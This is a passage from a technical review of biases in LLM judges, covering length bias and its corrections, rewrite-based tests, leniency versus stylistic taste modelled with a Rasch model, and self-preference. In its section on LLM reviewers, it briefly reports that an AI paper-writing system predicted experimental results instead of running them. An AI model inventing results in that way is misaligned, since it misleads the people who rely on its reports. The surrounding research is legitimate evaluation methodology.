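Adding the cue's direction made the judge mark down unaltered answers as if they carried the cue. Subtracting it from altered answers brought their scores almost back to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the result doesn't come just from disturbing the model. A direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching direction, but about three to four times the effect of a random one.

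The cues therefore seem to share part of their representation. That part could include a general signal that an answer deserves a lower score, in which case subtracting it might also make the judge score bad answers too highly. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to control the score, and other routes through the model may also affect it. They also fitted the directions to pairs in which the score had moved by at least two points, so the directions describe large score changes better than small ones.

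The hidden states are still useful for predicting which altered answers will lose points. Given one altered answer that would lose at least a point and one that wouldn't, a simple predictor based on these directions ranked them correctly 82% of the time on three benchmarks held out of training, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. An evaluator with access to the judge's internal states could use such a predictor to decide which verdicts to check by hand.

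### When a rewrite changes the substance

All these results depend on the quality of the rewrites. In the CALM tone test, differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the 2026 LLM judges changed their verdicts. Some rewrites affected almost every judge and others almost none. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the items where almost every judge was affected may be hard for any judge, or that their rewrites may have changed more than the tone.

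Rewrites that changed more than intended are easy to find. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate padding with a sentence about the benefits of exercise, but the longer version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. A judge may prefer it for the extra information. *VoirDire* (2026) warns that a widely used set of rewrites, meant to add only formatting or references, can also rephrase or expand the answer. In CALM's released data, most of the fake citations were attached to answers to the wrong questions, so a judge may have penalized them for being irrelevant. Lukassen and colleagues generated new citations.

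Better instructions help only up to a point. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) instructed Gemini 2.0 Flash to preserve each answer's content and structure "as much as possible", but someone still has to check whether it did. A sensible approach is to list the answer's claims, steps, warnings and hedges before rewriting it. A reader who doesn't know the judges' verdicts then checks the rewrite for anything missing, added, or stated with more or less confidence. A program can compare length, formatting and the features that were supposed to stay the same.

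Smaller effects require checking more rewrites. If 5% of the rewrites damage the substance, and the judge rightly changes its verdict on all of them, those rewrites alone produce an excess of 0.05. If a check of $n$ randomly chosen rewrites finds no damage, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true damage rate is about $3/n$. That bound is about 5% after 60 rewrites and 1% after 300.

Two kinds of control make the results easier to interpret. One is a plain paraphrase that leaves the target feature alone, which shows how much the judge reacts to any rewriting. The other is a change that ought to affect the verdict. As well as testing answers padded with filler, *Judging the Judges* (2026) pairs complete answers with truncated ones. Its judges disagreed about filler, but all of them chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the disagreement didn't come from a general inability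 to recognise a more complete answer. CALM has a similar control in which the reasoning becomes nonsense, and the 2026 judges missed this in only 2 to 10 cases per 100 beyond chance. That test is very easy, though, since one of the broken explanations involves unicorn horns and a dragon's scale.

### Rewriting along a whole dimension

These experiments change features such as tone or length one at a time. The 2021 tourism study edited a whole group of features by hand, for human readers. Editing features as a group would also work for LLM judges if researchers combined it with double rewriting.

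Take Biber's first dimension and a question about why a phone dies in the cold. An involved answer might be:

> Your phone dies faster in the cold because the reactions inside its battery slow down. If it shuts off, it should warm up before you charge it. It'll probably turn on again by then.

An informational version might be:

> Faster battery drain in the cold results from a slowdown of the battery's internal reactions. After a shutdown, charging is inadvisable before a return to warmth. Reactivation is probable at that point.

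Both versions have 32 words and no formatting, and both keep the hedge about the phone turning on again. The involved version has four nouns, three contractions, "your" and "because". The informational version has eleven nouns and no contractions, "your" or "because". But "Don't charge it" is an instruction, while "charging is inadvisable" is only advice. In a safety warning that difference would be part of the substance, so the pair would need another draft.

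A real test would start with answers long enough to give reliable counts. The instruction to the rewriter should list what has to stay the same and describe the situation as well as the features, for example "explain this to one person, as if talking". A model that only receives a list of features may add contractions to otherwise formal prose. The rewriter rewrites each answer twice, once in each direction, and the judge compares the results in both orders. The rewriter should come from a different model family than the judge, in case the judge favours its own family's prose.

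The next step is to count the features in both versions, since the rewriter may have moved the answer less far than intended or along other dimensions too. Nominalisations such as "reactivation", for instance, count towards Biber's third dimension. The analysis can allow for this by using the measured shifts. If $\Delta D_d$ is the difference between the two versions on dimension $d$, and $\Delta L$ is any remaining difference in length, then

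$$\ln \frac{P(\text{first version wins})}{P(\text{second version wins})} = \sum_d \delta_d\, \Delta D_d + \gamma\, \Delta L$$

This is the vote model without the ratings, which cancel because both versions come from the same answer. If dimensions 1 and 3 always change together, the regression can't separate their effects. The researcher can prevent this by requesting some rewrites that change only one of them and some that move them in opposite directions.

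Comparing only two versions of an answer can't show whether judges prefer a moderate style, so adding a third version between them would help. It would also help to run the test separately for personal advice and factual questions.

Further rewrites can show whether the judge responds to the group of features as a whole or to individual features in it. One rewrite changes only the pronouns and contractions, another only the nouns and adjectives, and a third changes everything. Suppose each partial rewrite shifts the log-odds by 0.2. If the full rewrite shifts them by about 0.4, the features affect the judge separately, and a dimension score is just a convenient summary of their effects. If it shifts them by 0.9, the judge is responding to the combination, which an experiment on one feature at a time would miss.

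## Testing judges for length bias

A judge has length bias if length changes its verdicts while the substance of the answers stays the same. This is hard to test because longer answers usually say more. Suppose someone asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep, and a model replies that they keep for about a week in the fridge. Either of these sentences would make the reply fourteen words longer:

- Throw them out if they have been at room temperature for over two hours.
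- Eggs are a popular food, and many people wonder how best to store them.

The first could prevent food poisoning, and the second is padding. A judge should reward only the first, but word count doesn't distinguish between them, and real answers often contain both.

Padding is easy to define for a few kinds of request. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 prompts that need only a short reply, such as a request for the capital of Australia or a one-line shell command. They wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each and counted how many more characters each of 76 models used. Some of the excess may still be useful, such as a warning that a command deletes files. Most requests have no such baseline. People would disagree, for example, about when an explanation of inflation is complete.

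### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Its developers originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues later showed that this made the benchmark easy to exploit. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

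Their correction predicts each verdict from three terms. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$,

$$\ln \frac{P(m \succ b)}{P(b \succ m)} = \underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

$L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because of the tanh function, each further increase in length has a smaller effect. The function equals 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, convert the result to a probability,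 and average over the instructions.

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.2 and a length coefficient of 1, and always writes answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The instruction term is 0.3 for one instruction and −0.3 for another.

| | First instruction | Second instruction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the length term | 70.3% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| Without it | 52.5% | 37.8% | 45.1% |

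The model appears to beat the baseline only because its answers are longer.

After the real correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although chance could explain the increase ($p = 0.07$). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still reflected voters' preference for length. The closer match suggests the judge had favoured length more than voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected score was free of length bias.

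Dubois and colleagues also tested the penalty they put on the length term to stop developers from exploiting the correction by cutting weak answers short. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

### Information and desirability

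The request for as much detail as possible changed what GPT-4 Turbo said as well as how much it wrote, and the length term cannot tell these apart. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate them by describing the quality of answer $z$ to prompt $x$ as

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. $H$ is information mass, measured with conditional entropy, an estimate of how much information the answer contains beyond what the prompt determines.

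GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions and then judged them against its ordinary answers. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost more often than they won, and so did long answers full of unrelated detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The losses by longer answers are good evidence that the judge was not simply rewarding word count.

The formula is less convincing. The answers full of unrelated detail had about the same information mass as the ordinary ones, so entropy doesn't measure useful information. Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to low desirability, but they didn't measure desirability separately, so the formula can fit almost any result.

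A more informative answer isn't always better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied vision-language models as judges of answers about images. The judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but did little better than guessing when it was the wrong choice in 50% of pairs.

To compare answers of similar length, Hu and colleagues created AdapAlpaca. It has five sets of reference answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compares each answer with a reference from the same range. They also asked people to judge GPT-4's answers against both the original references and the matched ones. These are the percentages of comparisons that GPT-4's answers won:

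| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, original references | Judge, original references | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched references | Judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled rate because it differs from people's verdicts on the original references by as much as 24 points. But those people compared answers of different lengths, and the length-controlled rate estimates the result at equal length. It is fairer to compare the rate with their verdicts on length-matched references, where the gaps are about 6, 2 and 10 points. The 10-point gap is for the instruction that asked for relevance and logic as well as detail, so the regression may have removed some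 of the effect of real quality along with the effect of length.

When references were matched to answers by length, the results from AdapAlpaca's judge were within about a point of people's. The matching is loose, though, since a 50-word answer and a 190-word reference fall in the same length range. This may partly explain why concise answers still lost 70% of the time.

### Why the measurements from 2026 seem to disagree

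Recent studies give very different impressions of how much length bias remains, in large part because they changed and measured different things. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges tested. In *Judging the Judges*, some judges favoured longer answers and others slightly favoured shorter ones. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how well judges handled padding. In rewriting experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, the newest judges often stopped preferring a better answer once it had been padded.

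| Study | Answers compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Unaltered answers from different models | Correlation between length difference and verdict | Below 0.011 |
| *Judging the Judges* | An answer and an expanded copy of it | Share of verdicts for the longer version minus share for the shorter | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| Li and colleagues | A correct answer and a padded flawed one | Share of hard items judged correctly with and without padding | 10.6% to 84.7% |

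Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench, a benchmark with human verdicts on pairs of model answers. A correlation of 0.011 is tiny. If about half the verdicts favour each side, one standard deviation more length changes the chance of winning by only about half a percentage point. But a low correlation in unaltered answers doesn't mean that a judge ignores padding. Let $I$ be the difference in useful words between two answers and $F$ the difference in filler, so that the total difference in length is $I + F$. If the judge's preference is $aI + cF$, and useful words and filler vary independently, then

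$$\text{Cov}(\text{preference}, \text{length}) = a\,\sigma_I^2 + c\,\sigma_F^2$$

Length bias is $c$, the effect of filler on a judge's score. Suppose useful words and filler vary equally, and a judge adds 0.5 to the score for every hundred useful words and subtracts 0.5 for every hundred words of filler. The covariance between length and score is then zero, as it would be for a judge that ignored both. A judge that rewarded useful words and ignored filler would have a positive covariance despite having no length bias. Norman and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with judges that react strongly to filler.

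All 21 correlations are surprisingly close to zero. Where people had chosen a winner, the judges agreed with them 79–85% of the time, so any human tendency to choose longer answers should have appeared in the judges' verdicts too. One possible explanation is that the calculation mismatched length differences and verdicts. Each pair was judged in both orders, which reverses the sign of the length difference. If the analysis recorded which answer won rather than which position won, a consistent judge's two verdicts would cancel out, and the correlation would be zero whatever the judge preferred. The published definition doesn't rule this out. It therefore seems premature to give verbosity bias less prominence when validating judges with standard pairwise prompts, as Norman and colleagues recommend.

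*Judging the Judges* compared versions of the same answer, which is a more direct test. However, it had only 50 pairs, so each score has a standard error of up to 0.14. The preferences for length in Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) are clear, but the scores for GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) could easily be due to chance. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, all five judges had positive scores. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version that was meant to be expanded was actually shorter than the original, so preferring the longer version meant preferring the original.

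Li and colleagues padded only the flawed answer, so their test can show whether a judge rewards padding in a bad answer but not whether it penalises padding in a good one. Their measure also requires both verdicts to be correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 10.6%, but many of its failures probably had nothing to do with padding, because it judged only about 27% of the hard items correctly overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7%, with an overall accuracy of 89.7%.

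Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added fixed, harmless text to answers and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Together with Lukassen and colleagues' results, this suggests that weaker judges are more likely to reward padding, while many newer ones penalize it. Newer reward models seem to have changed in the same direction, since most of those in *One Bias After Another* (2026) were less accurate when the correct answer was verbose than when it was concise.

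### Length and the features that come with it

Long answers also tend to have more lists, bold type and explanation, so a judge that chooses them may be responding to any of these. *Judging the Judges* tested formatting separately by presenting the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Positive scores mean the judge preferred the longer or the Markdown version.

| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
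|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude had no clear preference for length but a strong one for Markdown. If it chose long answers on a leaderboard where they also had more formatting, a correction for length alone would partly adjust for the effect of formatting but attribute it to length. Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The human sample is very small, but the gap is large. The judges' preference for Markdown was generally strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, so some of it may reflect a real advantage in readability.

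None of these experiments can show how much of length bias is due to formatting. Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression can include other features, so one could add lists, headings, bold type and Biber's dimensions and see how far the length coefficient falls. But the features overlap, and the size of the fall would depend on how well each one was measured. A cleaner experiment would compare four versions of each answer: short and plain, short and formatted, long and plain, and long and formatted. Suppose that, compared with the short plain version, formatting alone raises the log-odds of winning by 0.5, padding alone raises them by 0.1, and both together raise them by 0.6. Most of the judge's apparent preference for long formatted answers would then be due to the formatting.

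Explanation differs from filler because a reason or an example is usually part of the substance. An evaluator who wants to know whether explanation raises a judge's ratings should vary explanation and filler separately.

Padding can also change register. One of Xu and colleagues' padded answers begins "Looking carefully at the passage, we can see that". This adds a first-person pronoun, a private verb, an "-ing" clause and a "that" clause, all of which count towards Biber's dimensions. If a judge gave this answer a lower score, the cause might be its chatty tone rather than its length. It therefore makes sense to use several kinds of filler and measure their dimension scores along with their word counts.

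### A procedure for testing a judge

Start with a complete answer of, say, 200 words, and list the points that it makes. Then write three more versions:

| Version | Points covered | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 200 words |
| Padded | All | 300 words |
| Cut | Half | 100 words |
| Cut and padded | Half | 200 words |

Comparing the full and padded versions measures how the judge responds to filler. Comparing the full and cut versions tests whether the judge detects missing content, but a judge that only counted words would also pass. The full version therefore also needs to be compared with the version that is cut and padded, which has the same length, so that word count alone can't determine the preference.

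The judge should see each pair in both orders and be allowed to call a tie. About 400 pairs are enough to estimate the difference between the two versions' shares of the verdicts to within 0.1. People should check the padded versions before the judge sees them, as with any rewritten answers. Xu and colleagues asked human raters about their padded answers and found no measurable change in perceived quality.

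The next step is to test the judge on unaltered answers from different models, since filler written for an experiment may not resemble models' normal padding. This test compares win rates on pairs whose lengths differ by no more than about 20% with win rates on all pairs. A proportional limit avoids the problem with AdapAlpaca's wide ranges. If a model's win rate changes a lot, length or something associated with it is affecting the evaluation, though the matched pairs may also involve easier or harder questions.

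The final step is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people. They need to see the altered answers themselves, because padding one of the answers may invalidate earlier human verdicts, as Li and colleagues point out. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, people also leaned towards longer answers, slightly more than LLM judges did.

A common way to measure length bias on unaltered answers is to take the judge's agreement with people when they prefer the longer answer and subtract its agreement when they prefer the shorter one. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) used this approach and found lower agreement when people preferred the shorter answer. It also recommends plotting agreement against the difference in length, because a single average can hide a bias that appears only at certain length differences.

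This measure can show a bias where none exists. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and the judge and the human rater each make independent mistakes in 20% of pairs, regardless of length. They agree 76% of the time when the rater chooses the longer answer, but only 50% of the time when the rater chooses the shorter one, because half of those choices are the rater's mistakes. The measure would show a bias of 26 points.

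A second group of human raters provides a baseline for the judge's agreement with the first group. If the second group's agreement with the first falls by a similar amount when the first group prefers shorter answers, the drop in the judge's agreement is not evidence that the judge is biased. The padded pairs are easier to interpret because the researcher can compare how often people and the judge choose the padded version. If people reject it as often as the judge does, correcting the judge's dislike of padding would make the judge agree with people less.

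## Separating a judge's leniency from its taste in style

Some judges give almost every answer a high score. This leniency is a general upward shift in a judge's scores or in how often it passes an answer, and the opposite is severity. A taste in style instead raises the scores of answers written in one way relative to those written in another.

Leniency doesn't change the gap between two answers' scores if the same judge raises both equally. If a judge adds a point to every score, an 8 and a 7 become a 9 and an 8. Leniency does affect the comparison if different judges scored the two answers. It also matters if the evaluation passes every answer that scores at least 8, because the 7 would now pass. It can also hide differences at the top of the scale, because a judge can't add a point to a 10 out of 10.

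In this invented example, three judges give four answers scores out of ten. Judge A adds a point to involved answers and subtracts one from informational answers. Judge B does the reverse, and Judge C adds a point to every answer.

| Answer | Style | True quality | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | Informational | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | Involved | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
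| 4 | Informational | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Judges A and B give the same average score, and it matches the average true quality, so neither looks lenient or severe. But A scores Answer 1 above the better Answer 2, and B scores Answer 4 above the better Answer 3. Judge C ranks the answers correctly, but at a pass mark of 8 it passes three of them when only one should pass.

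If the test had included only the two involved answers, judges A and C would have given identical scores. When all the answers share a style, a taste for that style looks the same as leniency. This is a practical problem with chat models because they share many stylistic habits. A judge that likes nominalisations and "-ing" clauses will seem lenient towards nearly all of them.

### The many-facet Rasch model

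Educational testing has a standard way to allow for strict and generous examiners. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) traces the many-facet Rasch model to Linacre's work in 1989 and calls it one of the most widely used models for assessments that depend on raters. In its simplest form, it predicts whether judge $j$ will give answer $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{score} = k)}{P(\text{score} = k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

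$\theta_n$ is the quality of the answer, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the judge, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching level $k$ from the level below. If $\theta_n - \tau_k$ is 1 for the step from 3 to 4, a judge with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3, while a judge with a severity of 2 is 2.7 times as likely to give a 3 as a 4. If the rubric has several criteria, the model also includes a difficulty for each.

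To adapt the model to style, add the judge's response to each dimension:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{score} = k)}{P(\text{score} = k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \tau_k + \sum_d \beta_{jd}\, D_{n,d}$$

$D_{n,d}$ is the answer's score on dimension $d$, and $\beta_{jd}$ is positive if judge $j$ gives higher scores as that dimension rises. Standardising the dimension scores so that their average is zero helps, because severity then describes how the judge treats an answer of average style.

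Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used similar terms in *Rating the Raters*. They had nine LLMs rate social media comments for hatefulness and gave each model a separate adjustment for each group the comments targeted. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were significant. For example, every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the model's general severity predicted. Dimension scores could replace the target groups here.

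The scores alone can't determine every term. If all the judges like informational prose equally, the model's predictions are the same whether we treat this as a shared taste or as higher quality in informational answers, because adding $c\,D_{n,d}$ to every $\theta_n$ and subtracting $c$ from every $\beta_{jd}$ cancel out. We can therefore use the scores to estimate how judges differ in taste and severity, but not what taste or severity they all share.

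Sachdeva and Boudol dealt with this by fixing each comment's hatefulness at a value calculated from human ratings, so a model's severity is measured relative to human raters. Another solution is to use rewritten answers. If two versions of an answer have the same substance, they have the same $\theta_n$, so a consistent difference in their scores must come from taste. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a related model for pairwise verdicts on altered prompts, with one term for the whole panel's reaction to an alteration and another for how each judge's reaction differs from the panel's.

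Differences in taste can matter more than differences in severity, at least among people. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. They attributed 11.5% of the variance to severity and 49.5% to how strongly each expert's ratings depended on features such as novelty or usefulness for teaching. The 49.5% is probably too high. The two shares add up to 61%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the whole model explains 42% of the variance. The experts also chose the labels for these features, so an expert who loved a paper may have labelled it differently. Dimension scores avoid that problem because a program computes them without using the rating.

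### Judges that pass too much, and judges that pass too little

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 LLMs as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. The judges typically passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides it because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passed 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, while one that passed everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

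Such a judge also shrinks the differences between models. If 90% of one model's feedback is valid and 70% of another's is, their pass rates will be 93.9% and 89.7%, so a 20-point gap becomes one of about 4 points.

A low rejection rate could mean that the judge is lenient or that it fails to notice mistakes. *Judging the Judges*, a 2024 paper unrelated to the 2026 study of the same name, separates the two by assuming that a judge applies the criteria correctly with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses "correct" with probability $P_+$. The shares of valid answers passed and invalid answers rejected are then

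$$\text{TPR} = P_c + (1 - P_c)P_+ \qquad \text{TNR} = P_c + (1 - P_c)(1 - P_+)$$

Adding these gives $P_c = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% applies the criteria in 21% of cases and passes 95% of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 83.8% of the valid feedback and rejected 53.5% of the invalid, so by this measure it is both more discerning (it applies the criteria in 37% of cases) and less lenient (it passes 74% of the rest).

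The conclusion changes under another common model, in which a judge forms an impression of quality, with normally distributed error, and passes anything above a threshold. The average impressions of valid and invalid feedback are then 1.08 standard deviations apart for the first judge and 1.07 for Gemini, so the two would be about equally discerning and Gemini would have a higher threshold. Pass rates at one threshold can't show which model is right, so it helps to ask judges for graded scores even when the final verdict is pass or fail.

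Jain and colleagues corrected for leniency by estimating each judge's two rates from feedback that people had checked. When they used feedback from five models, their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 points. The correction assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every model it assesses. If a judge passes more bad feedback when it is written in a certain style, that assumption fails, and the correction will favour models that write in that style.

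LLM judges can be harsher than human graders. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, while the other 11 judges averaged below them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, averaging 189 points below. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with human scores, so the correlation doesn't show how severe the judge is.

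With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the collection passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Subtracting the model's average error on 100 human-scored essays reduced that share to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing on their human scores. The correction removed the model's overall severity but left its disagreements with the human scores about particular essays, some of which may reflect taste.

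### Bunched scores and changes to the rubric

Some judges avoid both ends of a scale, which is called central tendency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found it in models that gave scores from 0 to 5 to clock drawings, which are used to screen for cognitive impairment. The models often gave a 1 to drawings that deserved 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved 5. Showing GPT-5 five examples of each score did not remove the effect.

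Sunkavalli found a similar pattern in the Brazilian essays, where judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this is an artefact, because essays with very high human scores include some that the human scorer overrated. A check on English essays with two human raters confirmed the bunching of scores toward the middle in two sets out of four, but showed none in the third and the reverse in the fourth.

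A judge that bunches its scores is lenient towards bad answers and severe towards good ones, so a single severity term doesn't fit it. Bunching can also be mistaken for a taste in style. If the better answers in a collection tend to be informational, a judge that marks down all good answers will appear to dislike informational prose. One remedy is to multiply the answer's quality, $\theta_n$, by a separate number for each judge, which is below 1 for judges that respond weakly to quality.

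The rubric can change scores too. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) varied the scoring instructions for the same answers. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1, instead of from 1 up to 5, changed 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores. Adding a reference answer with a score of 5 changed about 45%, though some of those changes may have been improvements. Updating the judge can also change scores. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. If the rubric or the judge changes between two evaluations, the effect could therefore be mistaken for a change in the models.

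### LLM reviewers and papers by LLMs

Leniency cannot explain why a judge favours one group of answers over another. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review with 100 machine learning papers written by people and papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. The reviewer, DeepSeek-R1, gave the LLM papers an average of 6.21 out of 10 and the human papers 5.94. In pairs with the same keywords, the LLM paper won 66% of the time and the human paper 26%. Other companies' models showed the same preference as reviewers.

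In the 15 pairs where the reviewer most favoured the LLM paper, people chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the LLM paper 33.3%. But 15 pairs is a small sample, and picking the largest gaps also picks the cases where the reviewer was most likely to be wrong.

The LLM papers were shorter, with longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Distinct words made up 43% of their text, compared with 26% for the human papers, though part of that gap comes from length, since this ratio falls as a text gets longer. The papers also differed greatly in substance. To save time, the system that wrote the LLM papers predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, and invented results can be made as tidy as needed. The reviewer may therefore have preferred the LLM papers for their findings as much as for their prose.

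A polishing experiment gives better evidence of taste. An LLM reworded human papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to preserve the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance threshold of 6. It also made the papers more like the LLM papers in vocabulary and length. The result is not conclusive, because polishing can make an argument clearer, and no people compared the two versions.

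### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from clinicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Leniency can't produce this gap, because even a generous judge has to put one answer first and another last. The quality of the answer can't produce it either, because every judge ranked the same answer.

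A judge may favour its own answers because of its taste in style. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they find easy to predict, whether or not they wrote it. A model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict. A judge may also favour its own answers because it agrees with their substance. For example, a model that believes a certain drug is the right treatment will recommend it and will also approve of other answers that recommend it.

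Changing the style of the answers can help separate a judge's leniency from its taste in style. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a judge chose its own answers than a panel of other models chose them. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 18.7 percentage points. It fell to 7.2 after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the judge's answers and its competitor's in the same "attractive" style. Most of the self-preference therefore depended on the original style, unless the rewriter also corrected mistakes that the judge had overlooked in its own answers.

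In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' own wording by having ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. After an adjustment for each judge's severity and each selector's quality, judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher. The difference fell to 0.003 points when two judges were excluded, each of which had put at least 81% of its ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion. The 0.18-point difference may therefore be another effect of bunched ratings, since a judge that barely distinguishes between selections will rate its own weak ones higher than other judges do.

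Judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own than to those labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. This bias is separate from both leniency and taste in style, and hiding which model made a selection removes it.

Uncertainty can also pass for self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed 89.6% of the measured effect, on average, to judges' difficulty in telling which answer was right. A useful test therefore needs an independent measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores in a regression that separates a judge's general leniency from its bias towards its own answers. They found a positive bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a negative one in Llama 3 8B, but they acknowledge that a judge's taste in style could be mistaken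 for self-preference. Adding the dimension scores would address this:

$$s_{nj} = \delta_j + \lambda_j h_n + \sum_d \beta_{jd}\, D_{n,d} + \gamma_j\, \text{own}_{nj}$$

Here $s_{nj}$ is the judge's score, $h_n$ is the human score, $\delta_j$ is leniency, $\lambda_j$ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and $\text{own}_{nj}$ is 1 if the judge wrote the answer. If $\gamma_j$ is large without the dimension scores but close to zero with them, the apparent self-preference was mostly a taste for the style the judge itself writes in.

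### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have estimated a judge's severity and its response to Biber's dimensions in the same statistical model. The studies of LLM reviewers and self-preference measured length, vocabulary and predictability, or changed a whole style at once. It is therefore unclear whether lenient judges tend to prefer particular styles, or how much of a judge's apparent leniency towards chat models is a preference for their style.

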